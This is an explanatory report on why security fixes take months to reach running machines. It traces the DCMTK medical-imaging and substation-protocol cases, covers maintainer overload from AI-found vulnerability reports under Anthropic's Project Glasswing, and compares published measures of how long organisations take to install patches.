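# The gap between writing a security fix and getting it deployed

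## The steps between a code change and a protected machine

A security patch removes a flaw that an attacker could exploit in software already in use. It passes from the programmers who write it to the project that publishes the software, then to the companies that build that software into their own products, and finally to whoever maintains the computer. The computer stays open to attack through that flaw until it runs the repaired code. AI systems now find flaws and draft repairs quickly, so more of the delay comes in the later steps.

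A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things its owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or shutting down a service. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. If attackers exploit a flaw before its vendor knows about it, the flaw is a zero-day. Once the flaw is public, usually with a fix, it is an n-day, where n is the number of days since then. Public flaws normally get a CVE, an identifier such as CVE-2026-50003, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. An advisory is a notice in which a vendor or government agency describes a flaw, names the affected versions and recommends a remedy. In the United States, that agency is often the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

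Programmers write a fix as a diff, the set of line changes to the source code, and a diff can be very small. CVE-2026-50003 is a flaw in DCMTK, an open-source toolkit for DICOM, the standard that medical imaging devices use to store and exchange images. A DCMTK program that fetches images from a server put an identifier supplied by the server into a filename without checking it. A malicious server could include "../" in the identifier and make the program write the file outside the folder its user had chosen. Debian (2026), the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux operating system, added the fix to its own DCMTK package. The fix removes one line and adds five, two of which are comments. The new code makes a cleaned copy of the identifier and uses that copy to build the filename. DCMTK's developers had added the same cleaning to a neighbouring part of the program after a flaw in 2022,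 but had missed this branch.

DCMTK is the upstream project, where the code originates. Everyone who builds that code into their own software or devices is downstream, including Debian and the makers of imaging systems. Downstream users often stay on an older version because they have tested it and know how it behaves. They then need a backport, which is a fix rewritten for the older version. DCMTK resolves issues only in its latest version, so others have to do the backporting. Debian 13 carried version 3.6.9 when the newest was 3.7.0. The change that backported five DCMTK fixes to 3.6.9 added 1,674 lines, more than 300 of them in one new test file.

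### Eight steps, and who takes them

After a flaw is discovered, somebody has to do each of the following before a machine is protected. Maintainers are the people with authority over a project's official code, and merging a diff means accepting it into that code.

| Step | Who acts | What can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the flaw | A researcher, user or customer | A vague report; no contact address; maintainers buried in false reports |
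| 2. Write the diff | Usually a maintainer, sometimes the finder | Nobody with the time or the knowledge; a repair that misses part of the flaw |
| 3. Merge the diff | A maintainer | Objections in review; failing tests |
| 4. Release a numbered version | A maintainer | Other unfinished work meant for the same version |
| 5. Publish an advisory | The vendor, or a coordinator such as CISA | An embargo, meaning an agreement to stay silent until a set date |
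| 6. Update downstream products | Software distributors and device makers | Ignorance that the component is inside; backporting; safety tests |
| 7. Install the update | The machine's owner or administrator | No slot for downtime; a site visit; fear of breaking something |
| 8. Run the updated code | The administrator or the user | A restart that nobody has scheduled |

The last step, restarting the updated software, is easy to overlook. A running program keeps its old code in memory even after an administrator replaces the file on disk. A server process therefore has to be restarted, and a new operating-system kernel usually requires rebooting the machine. Until then, an inventory tool that reads version numbers from the disk can count a machine as fixed while the machine is still running the vulnerable code.

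The order in which projects publish the code, the release and the advisory varies. A project that prepares its fix in private can publish all three on the same day. If a project merges its fix in the open, anyone can read it from that moment, even if there is nothing to install yet. Linux works this way, and a fix to its kernel can be public for weeks or months before it reaches an Android phone.

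### Two starting points for the same delay

Patch propagation delay is the time from the upstream fix to the corresponding fix in a given downstream product. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) traced Linux kernel fixes into Google's Pixel phones. They also called this interval the post-patch exposure window, because an attacker can start working from the fix on the day it becomes public. Their post-disclosure exposure window starts later, when the CVE is published, and applies to an attacker who follows CVE announcements and never looks at code. Both windows end when a fixed product ships, but for an individual machine the measurement has to continue until step 8.

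The DCMTK dates show how much the two counts can differ. The first fix became public on 12 May 2026 and the disclosure came on 30 June. An imaging laboratory that compiles its own copy of the toolkit and starts running the repaired code on 14 July would have a post-patch window of 63 days and a post-disclosure window of 14. A second laboratory that made the same change on 20 June would have a post-patch window of 39 days and no post-disclosure window. If the first laboratory's rule is to patch within two weeks of an advisory, its managers would see full compliance, even though the flaw was publicly readable for nine weeks before the machine was patched.

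The choice of starting point matters less when the later steps are slow. On Pixel phones, Shehada and Qian found a median post-patch window of 181 days and a median post-disclosure window of 149.5 days, a modest difference for waits that long. Those medians rest on only eight pairings of a flaw with a phone model, and nine more pairings still had no fix when the measurement ended. The choice matters much more upstream, in the monthly kernel branches that Google maintains for phone makers. Shehada and Qian could measure a post-patch window for 397 pairings of a flaw with a branch, but only 188 had any exposure left when counted from disclosure. In the other 209, the exposure had ended before the CVE was published, or Google had stopped supporting the branch by then.

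### DCMTK: a public fix with no release to install

Abhinav Agarwal, a software engineer at the data-security company Rubrik, found five flaws in DCMTK in the spring of 2026. He used ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and then checked the findings by hand, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Security Researcher Identifies Quintet of Bugs in Toolkit* (2026). One was the file-writing flaw, and two were memory leaks that could let repeated connections exhaust a service until it stopped. The fourth let a malformed query crash the program that serves imaging schedules. The fifth let an outsider without a password read scheduling records from outside the intended storage area. In a hospital that keeps separate lists, this can expose one department's or clinic's patients to another, as CISA noted in MITRE's *CVE-2026-52868*.

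The early steps went quickly. Agarwal's message to a public security mailing list, *OFFIS DCMTK* (2026), dates the report to the maintainers to 11 May, the first fix in the public code to 12 May, and the remaining fixes to no later than 29 May. The first public warning, CISA's advisory ICSMA-26-181-01, came on 30 June, seven weeks after the first fix. CISA's entry in the CVE database, MITRE's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Missing Release of Memory after Effective Lifetime* (2026), gives the same disclosure date and lists every version up to and including 3.7.0 as affected. The HIPAA Journal listed only versions before 3.7.0, which would wrongly reassure anyone running 3.7.0. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

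Agarwal returned to the case in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, an article for the RSA Conference, a security-industry event. It describes the seven weeks as a time when the fix was public but its importance for security was not. Its importance may have been public too. In Debian's copy of the diff, a comment says the change is meant to prevent path traversal (the standard name for the "../" trick) by malicious peers. Unless Debian added the comment, anybody reading the project's commits on 12 May could have seen what was wrong and where. The people who didn't know were those who rely on advisories, in practice hospitals and most of their suppliers.

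When the warning arrived, users had no numbered version to move to. CISA could only point to a snapshot, a copy of the development code as it stood, and advise them to take the next release once it existed. An earlier CISA notice on the same toolkit, *OFFIS DCMTK*, had listed a fixed version, 3.6.7. A supplier can test a numbered release, certify it and refer to it in a contract, while a snapshot may change the next day. Meanwhile, the project was collecting many repairs for its next version. An undated copy of its plan, DCMTK's *Next Minor Release 3.7.1*, shows 20 of 22 items closed. FreshPorts' *dcmtk*, a listing of software packages for the FreeBSD operating system, had version 3.7.1 by 10 November, so the numbered release came between 49 and 182 days after the first fix. FreeBSD's slower quarterly branch was still on 3.7.0 at that point.

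Debian's packagers did not wait for the release and finished their backport to 3.6.9 on 7 July, one week after the advisory. But Debian sends most routine fixes to its stable users in scheduled batches, and the only DCMTK repairs in the batch that Debian (2026) published on 11 July, version 13.6, were earlier ones. Debian's *CVE-2026-50003* records that the security team had classed the file-writing flaw as a minor issue, to be fixed in the unstable branch first and the stable one later, and had postponed the fix for older releases. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, but it affects only programs that use one optional storage mode and connect to a hostile server, which may explain why Debian rated it lower. By late October, Debian 13 had a fixed package but Debian 12 still did not, according to OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-50003* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source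 flaws.

All of this applies to people who install DCMTK itself. Most hospitals that have DCMTK have it inside an imaging system they bought and cannot rebuild themselves. The system's manufacturer has to learn that the toolkit is in the product, work out which version, and decide whether the advisory applies. It then has to make a new build, which needs conformance or safety tests and a maintenance window at the hospital, sometimes with an engineer on site. Agarwal advised hospitals to ask their suppliers whether the product contains DCMTK, which version it contains, whether the advisory applies, and when a patched build will ship. The first two answers would be in a software bill of materials, which is a supplier's list of the components in a product.

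Until a patched build arrives, a hospital can only limit the damage. Agarwal suggested keeping DICOM services on trusted networks, avoiding the vulnerable storage mode with untrusted servers, and running services in a mode where one crash does not take everything down. The article criticizes hospitals that treat "waiting on vendor" as a decision.

CISA published a further advisory on DCMTK on 1 December 2026, which JVN (2026), Japan's vulnerability database, lists as ICSMA-26-335-02.

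### A second case, in electrical substations

The same article covers four other flaws that Agarwal found with AI help, in libIEC61850, an open-source implementation of a protocol that carries control and protection traffic inside substations. The worst let an attacker without a password corrupt memory through the first message of a connection. In a laboratory build without the usual hardening, the attacker could also run code remotely. Fixes began to appear in public on 8 May, but the release and the advisory both came 76 days later, on 23 July. A bulletin from CISA (2026) confirms the advisory's date.

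Here the maintainers produced a numbered version on the day of the warning. A utility that installed it within hours would have had a post-disclosure window of zero and a post-patch window of 76 days. No utility could have installed it that quickly, because product vendors first had to build and test their own updates, and formal testing can begin only when a supported release exists.

In both cases the maintainers began committing fixes within a day of the report. Agarwal credits the quality of the reports, which gave root causes, exact lines and instructions for reproducing each flaw. He contrasts them with the AI-written junk reports that led curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, to end its bug bounty in January 2026. Two cases from one finder, who is also arguing for a change in practice, can't establish an average delay, but they show that months can pass after the code is written.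 Agarwal proposes a modest change upstream. When a fix has to become public before a release is ready, the coordinator should reconsider the embargo and issue an interim advisory that names the component, the versions at risk and the status of the fix.

A test that grades an AI system only on its diff stops at step 2. The fix for CVE-2026-50003 reached that step by 12 May, seven weeks before any hospital had a warning and eight weeks before Debian had a backport.

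## Getting a fix accepted and released by a project's maintainers

DCMTK's maintainers committed their first fix within a day, but they had only five well-documented flaws from one researcher to deal with. By June 2026, curl, the data-transfer tool, was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day. Thirteen CVEs were waiting for its next release, the most curl had ever had for a single version. Curl had received junk reports in earlier years, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, now wrote of a "tsunami" of high-quality ones (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*).

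### What maintainers do with a report

A maintainer first tries to reproduce the flaw by building the affected version and triggering the fault. A working exploit makes this quick. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that with an exploit attached it is "basically job done for an engineer".

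A crash that a maintainer can reproduce may still not be a vulnerability. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists questions that maintainers can answer: whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether somebody has already found the bug, and whether it falls outside the project's security boundary, the line between input the project treats as hostile and input it trusts. For example, a program that crashes on a damaged configuration file has a bug, but many projects wouldn't call it a vulnerability if only the administrator can write that file.

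Maintainers also judge how severe a bug is, which affects how soon they act. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared how Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers rated the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A project that trusted Claude's ratings would have treated almost twice as many bugs as urgent.

The maintainer next writes a fix or reviews one that somebody has offered, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, which DCMTK's developers failed to do in 2022. The fix has to pass the project's tests and often needs a new test. It may also need to be backported to each older version the project still supports. The project then publishes the release and the advisory.

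An AI system can draft a fix, but the maintainers still have to decide whether they want it in code they will maintain for years. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unexpected input to find crashes, now attaches patches from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's security agent. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced the change in *From Finding to Fixing* and conceded that many maintainers had received AI patches that took more effort to triage and review than they were worth. Google therefore tests that each patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks no existing test. During the trial phase, a Google engineer also reads every patch before the maintainers see it. This moves some of the review work from volunteers to Google's staff for one class of flaw in C and C++ programs.

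Ready-made diffs save maintainers only part of the work on each report, so a project can still fall behind if the number of reports rises. Suppose a project has ten hours a week for security, and each report takes five hours, including two to write the diff. It can handle two reports a week. With ready-made diffs, each report takes three hours, and the project can handle just over three a week. But if AI also raises the number of genuine reports from two a week to six, the project falls behind by nearly three reports every week.

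### Project Glasswing

The largest public record of this problem comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because misuse could cause harm. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that the company's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. A scan of open-source software had produced 23,019 candidates, of which Claude rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating.

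By then, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%) and published advisories for 65 of those 75. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed bugs. The 14% excludes these because they had no fix to deploy and their maintainers could hardly have acted on them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed before details became public. Some maintainers release fixes without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to scan for those fixes itself and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and several had asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

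The update also reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only finished patches. If so, it understates how long patching takes, because quick patches are finished first and 455 bugs were still open.

By November, many of the reports were much older. Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals on a public dashboard. In May, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first set to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public.

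| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The 90-day period can't explain all of the November gap. Maintainers had had the 1,596 bugs in the May column for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches were for these bugs, 967 would have no known patch. Some of the 967 must be duplicates, false alarms or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, because Anthropic had sent most of the May reports without checking them. Maintainers may have fixed others silently. But a backlog that large after five months fits Anthropic's third reason, overload, better than its first.

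The term "patched upstream" is a little vague. On its dashboard, Anthropic describes these as bugs for which maintainers have created and released a fix, but the glossary in *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has landed, which could mean a merged diff with no release. In the DCMTK case, the merge and the release were at least seven weeks apart.

### The dispute over the results

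In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity called the results a "staggering failure". Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that accompanies the dashboard. Most entries show little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the report, which lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. The project's name and the type of bug stay secret until the disclosure window closes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, broke down the 7,349 entries: 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn, 193 not yet reported, 4,866 reported without a recorded fix, and 217 fixed. More than 30,000 other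 findings aren't in the ledger, and most of those have had no human review. The 217 fixed entries are 0.6% of all 37,966 findings, but that figure mostly reflects how slowly Anthropic checks and reports its findings.

The ledger also seems to undercount fixes. On the same day, the dashboard showed 629. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. The ledger may instead lag because Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. Between the two dates, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15, so only the ledger supports the claim that fixing has nearly stopped.

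VulnCheck's tracking also points to an undercount. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel commits and the ledger itself, and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's 217 fixes. CVEs and fixes don't match one to one, since a flaw can get a CVE before it has a patch, and one FreeBSD bug on Anthropic's list has two CVEs. But these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Garrity knew of attacks using only two of the 442, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

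Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second entry for one of its own findings, so the jump in duplicates is not good evidence for Garrity's reading that other people were finding the same bugs while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Anthropic admitted that it had reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers had received the same bug from it twice. Garrity's September analysis has better evidence of rediscovery, because it identified 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

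Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were true positives. The company counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Maintainers still have to read both kinds of report, though they gain nothing from them.

The figures have confused other readers too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and blamed Anthropic for withholding details. On the best count available, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the bugs reported to them by November. That share is low, but it is about twenty times the 0.6% implied by VulnCheck's figures.

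### Reports without human review

To deal with its backlog of unchecked findings, Anthropic began sending them directly to projects that agree to receive them. It wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) that it had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends Claude's reports straight to enrolled projects. Maintainers get the reports sooner, with steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a proposed fix, but do the checking themselves. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline. On the service's page, *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs, so it offers little to those furthest behind.

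Penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings in 48 projects from an early version of the scanner. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong.

Curl's results were less impressive. On 5 November, Stenberg received a single email with 45 vulnerability reports and 23 ordinary bugs. Claude had rated 44 of the vulnerability reports low severity and one medium. When VulnCheck looked at 34 of these reports, curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and still had nine to assess. This does not contradict the testers' results, because they had looked at severe findings across many projects, while curl is a single, heavily examined program. But only the curl figures show how maintainers judged the reports. Stenberg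 did not complain about the volume, since curl had asked for the scan and somebody else would probably have found the same bugs.

Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 for the rest, for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also says it will try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large volumes of findings, and will include a candidate patch when its tools produce one.

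Anthropic has given $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations, and in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* it announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits. Credits pay for more use of the model, which can help with sorting and drafting, but they don't pay volunteers to review code.

### Teams that fix their own code

Fixes arrive much faster when the people who receive the findings also control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic said these patches came faster than open-source ones because businesses were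 fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Firefox is also open source, so the licence can't explain the difference. Mozilla has paid engineers who can write, review and release a fix without having to persuade anyone outside. The comparison is rough, however. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the Claude Security customers found but left unfixed, so there is no rate to compare with 75 of 530. It also gave no severities for the 2,100. And after a company patches its source code, the fix may still have to wait until the company installs it on its servers.

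### A queue for advisories

Advisories now wait in their own queue for review. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reviews them before using them to send automatic alerts to developers whose software contains the flawed component. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied advisories whose fixes showed signs of AI help. On 23 September 2026, they collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed. They then searched the histories of 7,643 code repositories for traces of AI coding agents and kept the advisories that cited a commit with such a trace.

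This gave 498 advisories. The researchers removed 29 because the "agent" was a human contributor called Devin, which is also the name of an AI coding tool. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a commit that credited an agent directly, with Claude named in 306. The other 21 cited a commit that only added instruction or configuration files for an agent. The AI-associated share of all reviewed advisories was 1.0% in 2025 and between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September 2026. The true share may be higher, because programmers don't have to credit an agent and some ways of merging code erase the credit.

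Segal and colleagues measured the time from an advisory's first publication, by the project or in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, to GitHub's review. The figures exclude the maintainers' own review of the diff, which happens earlier. The average wait was 21.95 days for AI-associated advisories and 19.45 days for others from the same months, a difference small enough to be chance. The average for July 2022 to August 2025 was higher, at 35.23 days, but a few waits of several years inflated it. GitHub typically took about a day or less in that period.

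The wait for GitHub to review an advisory grew for everyone during 2026. For advisories that projects published on GitHub themselves, the median rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September, so a developer who relied on GitHub's alerts could by then expect to hear of a flaw nearly six weeks after the project announced it. GitHub reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly output, and still fell behind. The researchers think a plausible cause is that there were too many advisories for the available reviewers, though they can't prove this from the timestamps.

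The study starts from published advisories, so it leaves out AI-written fixes that maintainers rejected or never read. It can't show whether AI help gets a fix merged sooner.

### Pauses in security work

Some maintainers responded to the load by pausing work on vulnerability reports. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that curl would handle none from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The project closed its submission form and ignored its security address. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) described maintainers who felt relieved almost at once and returned to features and neglected code that vulnerability reports had crowded out. Curl assigns its own CVEs, and organisations that do so must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such emergency came up during the pause. Curl continued to support paying customers, but no worried company bought a support contract.

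The maintainers had feared they would get too many reports to handle when they reopened. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed, low-severity vulnerability.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects such as Node.js and Express, followed curl's example and took a break from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) wrote in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. During the break, the foundation watched for emergencies, saw none, and published no CVEs. It still published a record 34 CVEs in September. By late October, it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025.

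Two quiet breaks are weak evidence that pausing is safe. Somebody who found a flaw in curl on 1 July had to wait 33 days to report it, and an attacker could have found the same flaw in the meantime. Curl's maintainers wrote in August that they didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but would be surprised if any had. Gascón justified the break by arguing that volunteers need rest to keep doing the work at all. Curl will probably pause again, and OpenJS expects to do so around the end of 2026.

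## How long organisations take to install released fixes, and why

Published estimates of how long organisations take to install a released fix vary widely. For vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, reports from 2026 give medians of 9, 43 and 87 days. A paper from the same year, covering vulnerabilities of every kind, gives an average of 1,732 days, or nearly five years, before a patch becomes available. The figures differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

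### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the fix on 1 June. On 11 June, CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. A hospital's scanner finds the flaw on a server on 21 June, and staff patch the server on 30 June. The hospital could truthfully report that patching took 29 days from disclosure, 19 from the KEV listing or 9 from detection.

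Measurements of patching time can also end at different points. A company with 200 affected computers might patch the typical one in nine days but take six weeks to patch the last, a forgotten server in a branch office. An attacker who needs access to only one computer could use that server to get in at any time during those six weeks.

Researchers also collect data from different groups of machines. A company that sells scanning tools can see inside its customers' networks, but those customers already pay to look for flaws. A company that scans the internet from outside also reaches organisations that have never bought a security product, but it mostly sees web servers and firewalls, not laptops.

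### Machines that are still open

When a study ends, some machines still lack the fix. Suppose an administrator watches ten vulnerable machines for 30 days. Staff patch six of them, on days 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 25, and the other four are still unpatched on day 30. Those four are called censored observations because the administrator knows only that they take more than 30 days to patch.

If the administrator leaves out the four unpatched machines, the median installation time is 8 days, halfway between 6 and 10. But only three of the ten machines had the fix by day 8, and it took until day 15 for half of them to have it. The median for all ten is therefore 15 days, almost twice as long. Nobody can calculate the mean without guessing when staff will patch the last four.

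The median for closed cases can even improve when patching gets worse. If staff had given up on the machines they patched on days 15 and 25, only four closed cases would remain, with a median of 5 days.

The calculation is harder if the scanner loses contact with some machines early, for example with two of the four open machines after day 8. A survival estimate includes each machine for as long as the scanner could observe it. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Each day that staff patch machines, the administrator multiplies the share still open by (1 − d/n), where d is the number of machines patched that day and n is the number that were open and under observation just before the patching.

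| Day | Open and watched (n) | Patched (d) | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 42% |
| 25 | 3 | 1 | 28% |

The estimate first drops below half on day 15, so the median is still 15 days. By day 25, an estimated 28% of machines are still unpatched. The figure would be 40% if the two lost machines were assumed to have stayed unpatched. The 28% figure relies on the assumption that staff patch the lost machines at about the same rate as the others, which is wrong if, for example, those machines are laptops stored in a drawer.

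### The 2026 measurements

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in the company's latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report began with an exploited vulnerability, putting exploitation ahead of stolen credentials for the first time.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports data on about 13,000 organisations from November 2024 to October 2025. These organisations fully remediated 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities they had, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43. They partly remediated another 58% and did not remediate the remaining 16%, according to Culafi (2026) in *Verizon DBIR*. A vulnerability that a company has patched on 499 of its 500 affected laptops would count as partly remediated.

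The 43 days is probably the median for only the cases that reached full remediation, like the 8 days in the example, because just 26% of cases did. A median for all cases would be longer.

The rise from 32 days may also be smaller than it looks. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, found two medians in Verizon's 2025 edition, 38 days for the whole KEV catalogue and 32 days for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. *Key Insights from the Verizon 2025 DBIR*, a post on ogwilliam's personal blog, gives the same two figures. If Verizon compared its new figure for the whole catalogue with the old one for edge devices, the like-for-like rise is 5 days instead of 11. Verizon may also have recalculated the older number. The comparison behind the fall from 38% to 26% looks more reliable, because GreyNoise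 gives 38% for the whole catalogue and 54% for edge devices.

Qualys, a company that sells scanning and patching tools, supplied some of Verizon's data and published a longer analysis in an appendix to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. It covers 1.01 billion records from November 2021 to October 2025, each for one KEV vulnerability on one machine. In the last of the four years, customers closed 480.2 million of 527.3 million cases. The closed cases had a median of 9 days from detection, the same as the year before. But the share of all cases still open had grown:

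| Days since KEV listing | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

For the closed cases of 2024–25, the median time from KEV listing to closure was 13 days. The share of all cases still open fell below half between 7 and 28 days after listing, probably in the third week.

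The main part of the Qualys report seems to have a larger problem of this kind. It reports that 11.9% of vulnerable machines were still open 90 days after KEV listing in 2025, while the appendix reports 20.6% at day 91. Qualys warns of slight differences because one analysis uses calendar years and the other runs from November to October, but this gap is large. Qualys describes the main report's records as running from detection to closure, so they may leave out cases that never closed. Excluding those cases from the appendix as well lowers its figure to 12.8%, close to the main report's.

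The 9% still open after a year may be too high, although Qualys warns only of an error in the other direction. Qualys counts 47.3 million cases as open at day 364, almost exactly the 47.1 million that were open when observation ended. CISA adds vulnerabilities throughout the year, so many of those cases had probably been listed for much less than 364 days, but Qualys seems to have treated them all as open for the full period. That would raise and flatten the end of the curve. Qualys takes the small drop between day 280 and day 364, from 9.7% to 9.0%, as a sign that organisations have stopped working on the remaining cases, but the curve would also flatten if few cases had been watched for that long. The problem affects the day-28 figures much less, because there it applies only to vulnerabilities listed in the four weeks before observation ended.

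According to the two tables of closures, customers had patched 16.6% of cases before CISA listed the vulnerability in 2023–24, but only 12.1% in 2024–25. This drop accounts for 4.5 of the 8.1 points by which the day-7 figure worsened. The other 3.6 points came from customers patching a smaller share in the first week after listing. Measured from detection, the share still open after a week rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%, so customers were only slightly slower once a scanner had found the flaw. The drop in patching before listing may be partly due to CISA, since customers have less time to patch before a listing if CISA lists vulnerabilities sooner.

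In October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's reported that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch exploited vulnerabilities and 107 days to patch those with no known exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's used February 2026 data covering vulnerabilities disclosed in the previous two years. The data came from Bitsight, which rates organisations' security largely by scanning their systems from the internet.

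| Source | Clock starts | Cases | Cases still open | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | Detection | One KEV vulnerability on one machine | Left out | 9 days |
| Qualys | KEV listing | One KEV vulnerability on one machine | Left out | 13 days |
| Verizon | Apparently detection | One KEV vulnerability across an organisation | Probably left out | 43 days |
| Moody's | Disclosure | Exploited vulnerabilities | Apparently included | 87 days |
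| Moody's | Disclosure | Vulnerabilities with no known exploitation | Apparently included | 107 days |

Verizon's median is much longer than Qualys's mainly because Verizon counts an organisation as finished only when it has patched its last machine. Moody's starts counting earlier, at disclosure, and seems to include unfinished cases, since Poireault describes half the exploited flaws as still unremediated after three months. Bitsight also sees many organisations that don't use a product like Qualys's, and the systems it sees from outside are often servers and network equipment, which take longer to patch than laptops.

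The comparison between 87 and 107 days is fairer because both numbers come from the same data. It suggests that organisations prioritise exploited flaws, but fix them only 20 days sooner. Some of that difference may come from the products affected, because attackers tend to choose widely used software, which often has better update systems.

Tenable, another contributor to Verizon's report, got results that look much worse than Qualys's. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorted KEV vulnerabilities by product type and found that in nearly every category, on average, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated. Development tools did worst, followed by virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer run many virtual ones. Qualys's customers, by contrast, had closed 91% of cases. Weighting may explain much of the difference. Totals like Qualys's mostly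 describe laptops and desktops, because there are so many of them. If a company patches all of its 1,000 laptops and none of its 10 virtualisation servers, it has closed 99% of its cases, but the average across the two product categories is 50%.

### What the 1,732 days measure

The five-year figure refers to "patch availability", not installation. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) analysed 245,456 CVE records from 2009 to 2024 and reported an average of 1,732 days, with a median of 1,335. For critical vulnerabilities, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity, the average was 2,024 days.

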